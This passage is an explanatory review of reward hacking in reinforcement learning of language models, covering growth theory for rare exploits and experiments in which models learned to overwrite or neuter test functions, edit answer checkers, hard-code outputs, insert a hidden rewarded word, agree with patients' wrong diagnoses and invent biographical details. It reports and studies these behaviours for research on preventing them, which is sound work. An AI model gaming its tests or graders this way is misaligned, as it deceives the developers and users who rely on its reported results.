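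Real GRPO loses much of its theoretical speed when successes are rare. The column for groups of 16 uses Bay and Yearick's exact formula for the average update. When *p* is far below 1/16, almost every group that contains an exploit contains just one, and θ rises at a speed of about √15 × *p*. The time then grows like 1/*p*, as with plain policy gradient, but is about a quarter as long. The square-root rule becomes accurate only once exploits are common enough to appear in most groups.

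Larger groups and normalisation still help rare successes. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a policy controlled by one number, and took the initial success rates from a real model's results on mathematics problems. After 150 steps with groups of eight, GRPO had raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts to 99%, compared with 88% without dividing by the standard deviation. The simulated successes stood for correct answers, but the algebra is the same for any rewarded response.

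The 1/*p* rule also implies that a rare exploit grows slowly for a long time. Under plain policy gradient, an exploit that starts at 0.1% takes as long to reach 0.2% as it then takes to go from 0.2% to 50%. A developer who checked the run at the halfway point would see almost no change. Multiplicative updates give more warning because each doubling takes about the same time while the exploit is rare.

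*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that plain policy gradient can be very slow when the policy rarely chooses the best action, even if that action would earn much more. In one example, three actions earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that began with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% soon favoured the best action, but one that began with 1%, 5% and 94% went through a long plateau. An honest attempt that earns partial credit could delay an exploit in the same way, because early updates would mostly make the honest attempt more likely.

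#### What the growth times assume

These times depend on simplifying assumptions, none of which holds in full-scale training. The assumptions are that the exploit always earns reward and nothing else does, all tasks are alike, no penalty or clipping limits the updates, the learning rate is constant, and each step follows the average update exactly.

The last assumption matters most for very rare exploits. At an exploit rate of 0.001%, a run with 1,024 rollouts per step would usually show no change for dozens of steps, and then the rate would jump when the first exploit appeared. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust each weight's step size to the recent size of its gradients, may also change the weights more than the table assumes when gradients are small. The logarithmic rule also applies to the number of updates rather than rollouts. A rejection sampler needs about 1,000 rollouts to find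 its first success at a rate of 0.1%, and about 100,000 at 0.001%.

The times also depend on how exploits are spread over tasks. If an average rate of 0.1% came entirely from one task in 25, the exploit rate on those tasks would start at 2.5%. Under plain policy gradient, it would reach 50% there about 22 times sooner than if every task started at 0.1%. These complications fit Deng and colleagues' finding that the starting rate alone did not determine onset.

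### Equally rewarded responses keep their odds

The growth model left out honest success. With honest solutions included, a well-known result gives a much more reassuring forecast for many tasks. It concerns training with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and a coefficient β sets its strength. Training then maximises:

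expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

If training could reach any distribution at all, the best one for a task *x* would give each response *y* the probability

π*(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

Here π_ref is the reference model, *r* is the reward and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each original probability by a factor that depends only on the reward. An exploit and an honest solution that both earn 1 get the same factor, exp(1/β), which cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

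π*(exploit) / π*(honest) = π_ref(exploit) / π_ref(honest)

So if honest solutions were 400 times as common as the exploit before training, they are still 400 times as common at the optimum. Mroueh's analysis of GRPO with a KL penalty gives the same type of formula, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not change this conclusion.

As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches a particularly simple distribution. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls it the filtered model. It is what one would get by sampling from the original model and discarding every response that the verifier rejects. Every remaining response earns reward, so the exploit rate equals the original hack share:

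hack share = *p*_hack / (*p*_hack + *p*_honest)

For an exploit with a starting rate of 0.1%, the result depends almost entirely on the honest success rate.

| Honest success rate | Hack share |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0% | 100% |

When honest success is 40%, the exploit rate rises from 0.1% to 0.25% as successes replace failures, but goes no higher. On a task the model cannot solve honestly, the exploit rate rises from the same starting point to 100%, as the growth model predicts. A low exploit rate is therefore weak evidence of what training will do on tasks beyond the model's honest ability.

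A few tasks that the model can pass only by exploiting can account for most of the overall exploit rate. Suppose the exploit rate is 0.1% on every task, and the model legitimately solves 90% of the tasks on 40% of its attempts but never solves the other 10%. At the start, exploits make up about 0.3% of all successes. In the filtered model, they make up 0.25% of rollouts on the solvable tasks and all rollouts on the others, so the overall exploit rate is 10.2%, even though the share of successes that are exploits hasn't changed on any task.

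In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) warn of this effect in measurements that pool successes across tasks. In their experiments, the pooled hack share would have risen by 0.057 even if training had done nothing except filter. Researchers who report only the pooled figure could mistake this rise for a growing preference for the exploit over honest solutions.

#### How much the penalty holds back

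The penalty can keep the exploit rate below these limits, but only if it is fairly strong. For a task where only the exploit earns reward and its starting rate is 0.1%, the formula above gives an exploit rate of 2.7% at β = 0.3 and 96% at β = 0.1. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, which gives almost exactly 100%. *Rate or Fate?*, an analysis of noisy verifiers (2026), similarly finds that any positive penalty prevents a complete collapse onto wrong answers, although the share of wrong answers may still settle very close to 100%.

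An exploit is sure to stay rare at every setting only if its starting probability is exactly zero. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that if the reference model assigns zero probability to rewarded responses, so does the optimum. As with discovery, this result applies only approximately to language models.

### Why real training departs from the optimum

The result about odds describes the best possible distribution, which training may never reach. Many recipes use little or no KL penalty. Without one, Dymetman notes, every distribution that always passes earns the same reward. A model that always edits the test file scores the same as one that always writes correct programs, or one that does each half the time.

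A small penalty does not guarantee that training reaches the filtered model either. The network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly, so training must end at a different one. Dymetman compares two alternatives in a toy case with five possible outputs, three of them valid. The first stays close to the filtered model and is valid 93% of the time. The second puts 88% of its probability on a single output and is valid 98% of the time. When the penalty is small enough, optimisation favours the second because it is valid more often. Dymetman argues that this pressure makes trained models concentrate on a few successful outputs. An exploit that works the same way on every task might be easy to concentrate on, though his analysis does not cover exploits.

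#### Common responses gain on rare ones

Plain policy gradient also changes the odds between equally rewarded responses. Li and colleagues show that, on a single task, if two rewarded responses have probabilities π₁ and π₂, then log(π₁/π₂) changes at the rate (π₁ − π₂)(1 − *V*), where *V* is the total probability of passing. The more common response therefore becomes more likely relative to the other until *V* reaches 1.

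This works against a rare exploit when honest solutions are common. Suppose all honest solutions count as one response that starts with a probability of 40%, and the exploit starts at 0.1%. By the time the model passes 99% of attempts, the exploit's share of passing attempts has fallen from 0.25% to about 0.02%. If honest solutions start at 0.02% instead, that share rises from 83% to 99.9%.

Treating honest solutions as one response may overstate their advantage. A correct program can take many forms, whereas an edit to the test file might be nearly the same each time. If the 40% is split evenly among 1,000 different programs, each has a probability of 0.04%, less than the exploit's 0.1%. The exploit is then the most common single response, so the same rule favours it. In a real model, similar programs share wording and reasoning, so reinforcing one also makes the others more likely. The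 outcome therefore depends on how updates spread between responses, and updates also spread between tasks.

#### One wrong answer across many tasks

A model uses the same weights for every task, so an update that makes an answer more likely on one task can make it more likely on others. Li and colleagues argue that this effect can amplify or suppress an exploit, depending on how many tasks reward it.

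Suppose a model sometimes gives the same wrong answer on all of its *N* tasks, and the verifier accepts it on *m* of them. The model's overall pass rate is *V*. On a task where the verifier accepts the answer, its reward exceeds the average by 1 − *V*, so the update pushes it up. On a task where the verifier rejects it, its reward is *V* below the average, so the update pushes it down. If the answer is equally likely everywhere and each update carries over equally to every task, the total push is

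*m*(1 − *V*) − (*N* − *m*)*V* = *N*(*m*/*N* − *V*)

The model therefore becomes more likely to give the answer when the verifier accepts it on a larger share of tasks than the model's pass rate. With 64 tasks and a pass rate of 47.5%, an answer that the verifier accepts on 16 tasks becomes less likely, while one that it accepts on all 64 becomes more likely. The threshold rises as the model improves, so training can amplify a wrong answer early on and suppress it later. At a pass rate of 90%, the verifier would have to accept the answer on at least 58 of the 64 tasks.

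In practice, each task is weighted by the model's probability of giving the wrong answer there, multiplied by how strongly an update on that task carries over to others. An answer that works on only a few tasks can still become more likely if the model seldom gives it elsewhere, because there are then few failures to make it less likely. Editing the test file would resemble a widely accepted answer if the file were writable in nearly every task. If the file were locked in many tasks, failed edits would make editing less likely, but only as often as the model tried them.

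#### The multiplication experiment

Li and colleagues tested this with a task small enough that they could calculate every probability exactly. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on the 64 products of two digits from 2 to 9, with 100 possible two-digit answers. The verifier always accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each problem, but the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64.

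Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained partly on examples of the wrong answers, so it already gave them some probability. At that point it was right 44.1% of the time and had an average hack share of 0.128. After 400 training steps, the hack share averaged 0.025 and accuracy was 97.4% when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, the hack share averaged 0.160 and accuracy was 84.0%.

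Unlike the suppression, the rise to 0.160 was inconsistent. Across ten runs with the universal wrong answer, the final hack shares ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, with a median of 0.11, which was below the starting value. Clear amplification appeared with a larger learning rate or a different training method. The table gives the average change in the hack share.

| Training method | Wrong answer accepted on one problem | Wrong answer accepted on all 64 |
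|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.0003 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.01 | +0.21 | +0.87 |
| GRPO, groups of eight, learning rate 0.001 | −0.10 | +0.62 |
| Plain gradient descent, learning rate 0.3 | −0.08 | +0.87 |

In every row, the hack share ended higher when all the problems accepted the same wrong answer. But whether it ended above or below its starting value depended on the learning rate. The headline figures of 0.025 and 0.160 came from choosing the smallest learning rate among those with nearly the best reward, which favoured less drift. At a learning rate of 0.003, the hack share rose in all ten runs where the problems accepted the same wrong answer, although the verifier's reward was just as high.

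To test whether shared weights caused the difference, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the transformer. The copies started from the same weights and trained for the same number of steps. The number of problems that shared a wrong answer then made almost no difference, and the copies reached 95.9% accuracy even with the universal wrong answer. This is strong evidence that shared weights were the cause, because the architecture and starting policy were the same.

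In another control, Li and colleagues separated the verifier's errors from the model's habits. They trained a model to give the same wrong answer with some probability on every problem, then kept that starting model fixed and varied only on which problems the verifier accepted that answer. Training suppressed the answer whenever the verifier rejected it on some problems, even when the verifier accepted it on half of them. When the verifier accepted it on every problem, training at the larger learning rate made it more frequent. Rewarding the error on some problems was therefore not enough to spread it when the model made it on all of them, because the rejections on the other problems counted against it.

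A KL penalty moved the results back toward the original odds, as the formula predicts. This did not help with wrong answers that only one problem accepted, because a penalty of 0.3 removed the suppression of those answers and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty preserves the model's original mix of honest and false successes, so it helps only when training would otherwise make that mix worse.

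#### Two patches of equal size

A developer repairing a verifier might count the false successes each repair removes. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that were equal by this count. Their model had learned one wrong answer that worked on all 64 problems and 64 others that each worked on a single problem. One repair removed the universal answer and the other removed the 64 separate answers, so each eliminated 64 pairs of a problem and an accepted wrong answer.

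With a learning rate of 0.003, removing the universal answer led to accuracy 38 percentage points higher than removing the separate answers did (95% interval: 22 to 55 points). At 0.001, the gap was only 8 points, and policies with separate parameters for each problem showed a gap of 6, so shared weights may have contributed little at that rate. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in all these conditions, so a developer who watched only the reward would not have noticed the difference in accuracy.

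#### How far the result reaches

The experiment differs greatly from training a coding agent. Its answers have two digits, so an exploit shared across tasks is the same string each time. Hard-coding expected outputs is also a shared strategy, but the text differs from task to task, and the experiment cannot show whether updates would carry over between tasks as well. The researchers also taught the model its wrong answers before reinforcement learning instead of letting it discover them.

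The exploit was also not rare, since the model gave the universal wrong answer about 3.6% of the time at the start. The push from other tasks is proportional to this probability, so by the same formula an exploit at 0.1% would begin with about one thirty-sixth of the push. Discovery and slow early growth would matter much more for an exploit that rare.

The formula is incomplete even in the small model. It covers only updates to the same wrong answer on different problems, and Li and colleagues found that other effects were about as large. They also found that, early in training, its predictions matched the direction of the exact changes for 93% of averages over problems but only 70% of individual problems.

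They suggest that this mechanism could explain why some studies find training robust to verifier errors while others find amplification. A false success that depends on the details of one task should spread less than a test-file edit that works on every task. This is still a hypothesis, because nobody has measured in a full-sized language model how much of an exploit's probability falls on tasks that reward it.

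## Training runs with planted loopholes

When researchers plant a loophole in the reward, an exploit that starts in well under 1% of a small language model's responses can end up in most of them. Because researchers control the loophole, they can train the same model on the same tasks with and without it, and attribute any difference in the exploit rate to the reward.

### A hidden reward for one word

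Prime Intellect used about the simplest exploit possible. Llama 3.2 1B, a model with roughly a billion parameters, wrote short texts and earned a hidden reward if the text contained a chosen word, such as "silver". The prompt never mentioned this reward. The total was

(1 − *w*) × visible reward + *w* × hidden reward

where the visible reward measured how well the text followed the stated instructions and *w* set the weight of the hidden one. Each run lasted 100 steps, with 128 rollouts per step.

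To vary the starting rate, the company asked for a story about an ancient forest and rewarded a different word in each run.

| Rewarded word | Starting rate | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

"Tuesday" reached 47.7% at step 100 and was still rising. A tester who read 100 stories from the original model would have had an 86% chance of never seeing the word.

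Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe, and that a low starting rate affects only how soon the exploit takes over. The table supports this down to about 0.2%, but the company tested no rarer words. The starting rates are what a sample of 640 stories would give if one contained "Tuesday", two "copper" and three "ocean". If that was the sample, the 95% confidence interval for "Tuesday" runs from about 0.004% to 0.9%, and even the order of the three rarest words is uncertain. A word with a true rate of 0.001% would have had only a 12% chance of appearing at all in a run's 12,800 rollouts.

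The company's table also shows the delay rising more steeply as the starting rate falls below 1%, although the company describes the relationship as flattening there. Between 7.81% and 1.56%, each halving of the starting rate adds about three steps to the delay. Between 1.56% and 0.16%, each halving adds about 25 on average. The delay looks flat only between "copper" and "ocean", which differ by one step. From "midnight" to "tuesday", the starting rate drops tenfold and the delay grows more than fivefold. That increase is between those implied by the growth times derived earlier for idealised GRPO and for plain policy gradient.

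Rarity may not be the only reason "Tuesday" spread slowly. A forest story can easily include a copper key or copper-coloured leaves, and rewarding "copper" barely changed the rest of the vocabulary. Rewarding "Tuesday" shifted nine other words that the company was tracking by more than five percentage points, with "iron" up by 20 and "crystal" and "lantern" becoming less common. An exploit that fits badly with the model's usual responses may take longer to spread than an equally rare one that fits well. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) seeds exploits into the model before training, which gives researchers more control over the starting rate.

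Prime Intellect sells training services, and its post offers free credits to readers who run similar experiments on its platform. The company therefore has some interest in showing quick, cheap effects, and one of its runs took 30 minutes and cost $0.64. The post gives a single figure for each condition and no spread between repeated runs, so differences of a few steps may be noise. But the company also released the environment, which makes the results easy to check.

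### Competition from the visible task

The model learned to exploit the same hidden reward at different speeds, depending on how much reward it could gain from the visible task. In these runs, the hidden word was "silver", and the prompt contained up to nine checkable rules, such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences.

| How the visible task was scored | Visible reward during training | Steps to 50% |
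|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

If no text can pass, or if every text passes, all rollouts get the same visible score and only the hidden word distinguishes them. When some texts follow the rules better than others, part of each update goes towards following the rules. This slowed the exploit but did not stop it, since "silver" reached 50% in all five conditions.

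Whether training reinforces an exploit on tasks the model already solves depends on whether the exploit earns more than a correct solution alone. Prime Intellect added the hidden reward to the visible one, so a perfect text with "silver" always scored higher than a perfect text without it. Editing a test file usually earns only the same pass as a correct program, so easy tasks should protect the model from learning that kind of exploit. The coding experiments below support this.

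Forbidding the exploit in the visible task also failed. The company banned words containing the letter "v", including "silver". The model started using "silver" more readily than before, probably because so many ordinary words contain a "v" that the rule was hard to satisfy anyway. The visible score stopped improving, and the hidden reward was the main thing left to gain.

#### An instruction that backfired

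In another set of runs, the prompt included an instruction not to write about metals or metallic colours. The 1B model took up "silver" at step 41 with this instruction and step 64 without it. A 3B model took it up at step 53 with the instruction and step 66 without it.

Prime Intellect summarises this as a case where telling a model not to reward hack had the opposite effect, but the instruction prohibited a topic and did not mention rewards or cheating. The company suspects that naming metals made the model more likely to produce related words, and that small models handle "do not" poorly. If so, the instruction may have raised the starting rate of "silver", and the faster takeoff would be another effect of the exploit being more common at the start.

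The opposite instruction, that the model could optimise for any scoring pattern, brought takeoff forward to step 51 in the 1B model, but the 3B model did not take up the word within 100 steps. So few runs are weak evidence about how prompts affect training in general, but they do suggest that a prompt that lowers the exploit rate in a test of fixed weights, as Dreadnode's did, needs to be tested again during training.

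### Reward variance at takeoff

Prime Intellect also measured how much the hidden reward varied within each group of rollouts. The variance was close to zero for most of a run's early phase, because almost no text contained "silver". The share of texts containing the word then rose to about half over roughly 20 steps, and the variance rose with it. In every run where the exploit took over, the variance peaked within two steps of takeoff, when between 34% and 58% of texts contained the word. The variance then fell towards zero as the word began to appear in nearly all texts.

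This peak occurs because a reward that is either 0 or 1 has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of rollouts that earn a 1, and this is largest when *p* is one half. The peak therefore coincides with takeoff and gives no advance warning. The rise before it is more useful, since the variance is already about a fifth of its maximum at an exploit rate of 5%, but by then a direct count would also show that exploits are increasing.

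A developer who doesn't know about a loophole can measure only the total reward, and honest learning produces the same burst of variance in that total. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports that a model's success rate on a problem rose by 0.16 to 0.18 by the next visit if the model had solved it in one to six of eight attempts, but by only 0.05 or less at the extremes. A burst of variance shows that some rewarded behaviour is spreading quickly, but someone has to read the rollouts to find out whether it is an exploit.

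### Rewriting the tests on LeetCode problems

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built an environment where a model can learn to write code that defeats its grader. They trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. Each prompt mentions that the grader will call a function named run_tests(). If the model's answer defines a function with that name, it replaces the grader's own, so the model in effect grades its own work.

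An answer earns a reward of 0.5 if the code compiles and another 3 if it passes the tests, whether the tests are the real ones or the model's replacement. The exploit therefore earns no more reward than a correct program. Deng and colleagues used the same loophole and rewards in one of their two environments.

Wong and colleagues had released an earlier version of this environment in December 2025. Before training, the model overwrote the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers, which matches a single attempt in 1,130. After 200 steps of GRPO with the loophole open, about 79% of its answers on held-out problems were wrong programs that passed only because of the replacement tests. Another 14% solved the problem but also overwrote the tests. The same training with the loophole closed left the exploit rate at about 0%. Since the model, problems and algorithm were the same, the open loophole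 must have caused the rise.

The held-out problems used other names for the test function, such as verify_answer, so the model had not just learned to write run_tests(). Its replacements also varied. Some did nothing, some printed results without checking them, and some checked only the easy examples given in the problem.

The 14% matters for the theory because the exploit had also spread to problems the model could solve. At least two thirds of the trained model's correct answers came with overwritten tests. If training had only filtered out failures, exploits would have taken over the problems the model could never solve and stayed rare on the rest. Overwriting the tests doesn't lower a correct program's reward, and it lets a program with a hidden mistake pass. It also works on every problem, like the universal wrong answer in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment.

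When the prompt explained that the test function checks answers with assertions and raises an error if one fails, the exploit rate after training was about 21% instead of 79%. This result comes from a single run, but it raises the possibility that part of the 79% reflects a misunderstanding of what run_tests() was for. The closed-loophole control rules out a misunderstanding that the model had from the start, but not one that training reinforced because it happened to earn reward.

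#### Ten seeds and easier problems

The 2025 version had three runs per condition. For the 2026 paper, Wong and colleagues ran each condition ten times, each with a different random seed and problem order, and extended training to 400 steps of 256 rollouts. They count a run as hacking once exploits outnumber correct answers, which can happen before exploits make up half of all rollouts.

On the standard problems, which the model initially solved about 20% of the time, it hacked in all ten runs. On an easier set of the same size, which it initially solved 49% of the time, it hacked in six of ten runs, and exploits took over about 70 steps later on average. The delay is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001). The difference in how many runs involved hacking is less certain, since a gap that large would arise about 9% of the time if problem difficulty had no effect.

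To check whether easier problems only postpone the exploit, the researchers continued the runs on the easier set to 800 steps and saw only minor changes in the exploit rate. So with the same model, loophole, algorithm and problem difficulty, the random seed determined whether a rare exploit took over or stayed rare for the whole run. One run in which the exploit stays rare is therefore poor evidence that it will stay rare in the next.

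#### Exploits that pay less than honest work

The same paper describes two other environments, where the exploit is less clear-cut than rewriting a test. In one, the model answers medical questions from patients who suggest a diagnosis, and half of the suggestions are wrong. An answer that agrees with a physician's earns 1, while an incorrect answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5. The model learned to agree with patients more often, which earns less than a correct answer but more than other incorrect answers.

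In the other environment, the model writes short biographies and is rewarded for detail, accuracy and quality. With equal weights, training raised the average accuracy score from 0.23 to 0.49. When Wong and colleagues doubled the weight on detail and changed nothing else, the detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 and accuracy fell to 0.11, because the model filled its biographies with invented dates, names and places. The model would have earned more by supplying that much detail accurately, but inventing it was evidently easier to learn. Unlike test overwriting, neither behaviour was new to the model, so these two environments provide little evidence about exploits that start near zero.

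### A fall before the rise

The exploit rate does not always climb steadily. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two models, Phi-4-mini (about four billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 3B (about three billion), write access to the test function on LeetCode problems and recorded what happened at every step. Training used the same rewards as Wong and colleagues' environment and lasted 200 steps of 256 rollouts. Wu and Tang chose models released before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became a standard part of training, so that earlier exposure to it could not explain the hacking.

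From the first step, a large share of rollouts tried to rewrite the tests. Most failed because the replacement tests contained real assertions that the model's program could not pass. These attempts became less common over the first ten steps or so, and until about step 25 the models mostly tried to solve the problems but rarely succeeded. Then they began rewriting the tests again, this time replacing the assertions with print statements that could not fail, and this version soon dominated. Wu and Tang saw the same sequence in all five seeds for both models.

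By the end of training, Phi-4-mini used the exploit on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%. Copies trained without write access, but given it for the test, used the exploit on 2.5% and 1.9%. Learning the exploit also left Phi-4-mini worse at solving problems honestly. With write access removed, it solved 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for the copy that had not learned the exploit.

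At step 20, attempts to cheat were declining and honest attempts were increasing, so someone who checked the models then might have concluded that training was correcting the problem. A count of successful exploits would also have been misleading, because it would have been low from the start even though the models were already trying to rewrite the tests. AISI and Dreadnode counted failed attempts when they tested fixed models, and these results are a good reason to count them during training too.

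Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned more about what a passing output looks like during the period of honest attempts, which then helped them cheat more effectively. That is possible, but two separate trends would produce the same curve. Rewrites with real assertions were common and usually failed, so training made them rarer. Rewrites with print statements were presumably rare at first and usually worked, so training made them more common, but this took time because they started from a low rate. If so, the models never returned to an exploit they had given up, and the fall gives no information about the later rise.

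#### Limiting honest reward

The researchers then tested whether the second rise happened because the models earned too little reward from honest solutions. On a mixture of easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never adopted the print-statement exploit. Llama, which solved fewer of the problems, still adopted it.

Changing the difficulty changes many things at once, so Wu and Tang also kept the problems and the loophole the same and varied only how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. They tried limits of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10. In both models, the exploit took over sooner when the limit was lower. This is the most direct evidence in any of these studies that honest success holds an exploit back.

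It also agrees with Wong and colleagues' easier problems and with Prime Intellect's results, although the latter appear to conflict with it. In all three sets of experiments, the exploit spread fastest when the model had little to gain from honest work. The results disagree only on tasks the model had already mastered, where the word exploit earned a bonus on top of the full score and the test exploit did not.

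Model size and earlier training made little difference in the range the researchers tested. Under the same conditions, Qwen3-4B ended at 79.0% and Qwen3-8B at 75.2%, although both had been through reinforcement learning before the experiment. The Qwen3-4B figure almost exactly matches what Wong and colleagues found in their own version of the environment.

### How planted loopholes differ from accidental ones

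These experiments show that rewarding a rare exploit can make it dominant. They can't be used to estimate what share of real loopholes would lead to the same result, because researchers choose loopholes and settings that will produce the effect. Prime Intellect picked its words by trial and error. Wong and colleagues found that hacking appeared within a reasonable number of steps only when the problems were fairly hard, and they kept problems of that difficulty. Wu and Tang say that write access to the grader is not typical of production systems, where restricting the model's permissions would be an easier fix.

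A planted loophole also tends to be available on every task. In these environments, one rewritten test function passes any LeetCode problem, so each success reinforces the same short piece of code. Accidental loopholes may each affect only a few tasks and need a different trick each time. EleutherAI found Qwen 3 models slow to learn exploits in an environment closer to the accidental case, with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. It suspects that these models don't readily carry a tendency to hack from one coding problem to another. Yet Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite tests in all of Wong and colleagues' runs on the standard problems, where the same trick worked each time. The contrast fits the theory that an exploit spreads more easily when many tasks reward it, although the two environments differ in other ways too.

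Experiments with planted loopholes could also understate the problem. The models here had one to eight billion parameters, and Wong and colleagues turned off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning. A larger model that reasons at length might find loopholes that these models never would, and full-scale training gives it far more attempts. Wong and colleagues also caution that real exploits are likely to be more varied and harder to label than theirs, so measurements of the exploit rate in real training would probably miss some. Estimating how often training amplifies the use of accidental loopholes would require a sample of them from actual training sets, including those no model learned to use.

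## Training runs in which the exploit stayed rare

Several models have trained for hundreds of steps with a rewarded exploit available and never learned to use it. Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning works well despite a faulty verifier. But in many of these runs the exploit was hard for training to amplify, and some of the models did learn to cheat after a small change to their earlier training.

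### Six models that left the loophole alone

Khalifa and colleagues built a number puzzle in which the model can edit both the puzzle file and the file that checks its answer. The prompt tells the model that it will earn reward only if the test passes. If the model can't reach a target of 57, it can change the target to a number it can reach, or replace the checking function with one that always returns "True". Either trick earns the same reward as a correct expression, because training doesn't use the researchers' exact check against the original puzzle.

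In the initial GRPO runs on eight off-the-shelf models with three to eight billion parameters, only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat.

Each run made five passes over at least 3,000 puzzles with eight rollouts per puzzle, for a total of at least 120,000 rollouts. An exploit that a model used once in 10,000 attempts would have appeared about a dozen times. The other six models must have cheated less often than that, or training must have reinforced honest solutions more than their few successful cheats.

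### A few hacks in earlier training data

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues did this with about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping the 15,599 that passed the tests. Roughly 187 of these (about 1.2%) were hacks. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer.

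After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. When they went through the same reinforcement learning as before, several began to exploit the loophole within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not learned to cheat in the first experiment, ended up cheating on 96.3% of puzzles when it always chose the most probable next piece of text, and on 85.0% when it sampled at random. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

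To check that the hacks in the fine-tuning data were responsible, the researchers removed them and trained Qwen2.5-7B again. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, its best result under any condition. A tester who saw only a near-zero exploit rate before reinforcement learning could easily have missed the difference between the two versions.

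However, the two versions may have started at different exploit rates. A model that copied its fine-tuning data perfectly would cheat in 1.2% of attempts, while one that had never seen a hack might cheat in 0.001%. Both rates would look like zero on a graph, and even at the higher rate, a test of 100 rollouts would find no cheating about 30% of the time. So the experiment shows that earlier training matters, but not that two models with identical exploit rates would have diverged.

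#### Varying the share of hacks

Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. The amount of training was the same at each percentage. The table gives approximate exploit rates after reinforcement learning.

| Model | 5% hacks | 10% or 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
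| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

In all three models, cheating rose most slowly when 5% of the solutions were hacks. For Llama, the share of hacks affected only how soon cheating took over.

The number of hacks alone can't explain these results. Llama 3.2 3B's exploit rate stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on about 187 hacks among 15,599 solutions, but reached about 80% after fine-tuning on 100 among 2,000. The larger set contained far more honest solutions, which probably made the model better at the puzzle and left it with less to gain from cheating. Similarly, Qwen2.5-3B cheated on about 60% of puzzles without fine-tuning, more than after fine-tuning on any of the three contaminated sets.

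Fine-tuning also affected which exploit a model used. Qwen2.5-7B almost always replaced the checking function. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. A test that counted only edits to the checking function would have measured an exploit rate of zero for Qwen2.5-3B.

#### Cheating on other coding tasks

The researchers tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, to see whether the habit carried over. They showed each model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. A language model then checked the solutions for hard-coded answers. Its labels agreed moderately to substantially with human labels.

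Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% in the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41% after reinforcement learning on the puzzle. In Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 3% to 38%. In Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning caused most of the increase. On harder LeetCode problems, the final share was between 10% and 14% for the three models.

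These percentages are hack shares, so they would overstate how often the models cheated across all attempts. The new tasks also resembled the puzzle in that the prompt kept the two-file format and again told the model it would earn reward only if the tests passed. Still, the models had learned to rewrite a checker and were now hard-coding answers, so they had picked up more than one trick.

### Honest examples that taught cheating

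Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data protected Qwen2.5-7B, but training on only honest answers can still make a model cheat more. In another experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems in which one of the listed tests was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by including a special case for that one. A system prompt urged the model to do this if necessary, and it did so 28% of the time.

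The researchers checked the solutions with a language model and by hand and kept only the honest ones, which left 146 examples. They deleted the system prompt from these examples and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them. The model then cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the system prompt in, cheating fell.

The most likely reason is that fine-tuning also taught the model the reasoning behind each answer. That reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the examples, and in about a third it included an intention to pass them. Some examples considered a special case before settling on an honest program. Without the system prompt, the model was learning to think about passing the tests when nobody had asked it to.

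The same examples reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had already cheated often. Even in those models, deleting the prompt led to more cheating than leaving it in. The result therefore seems most relevant to models that start with a low exploit rate. It comes from fine-tuning on fixed examples, and the researchers did not test whether reinforcement learning would amplify the tendency.

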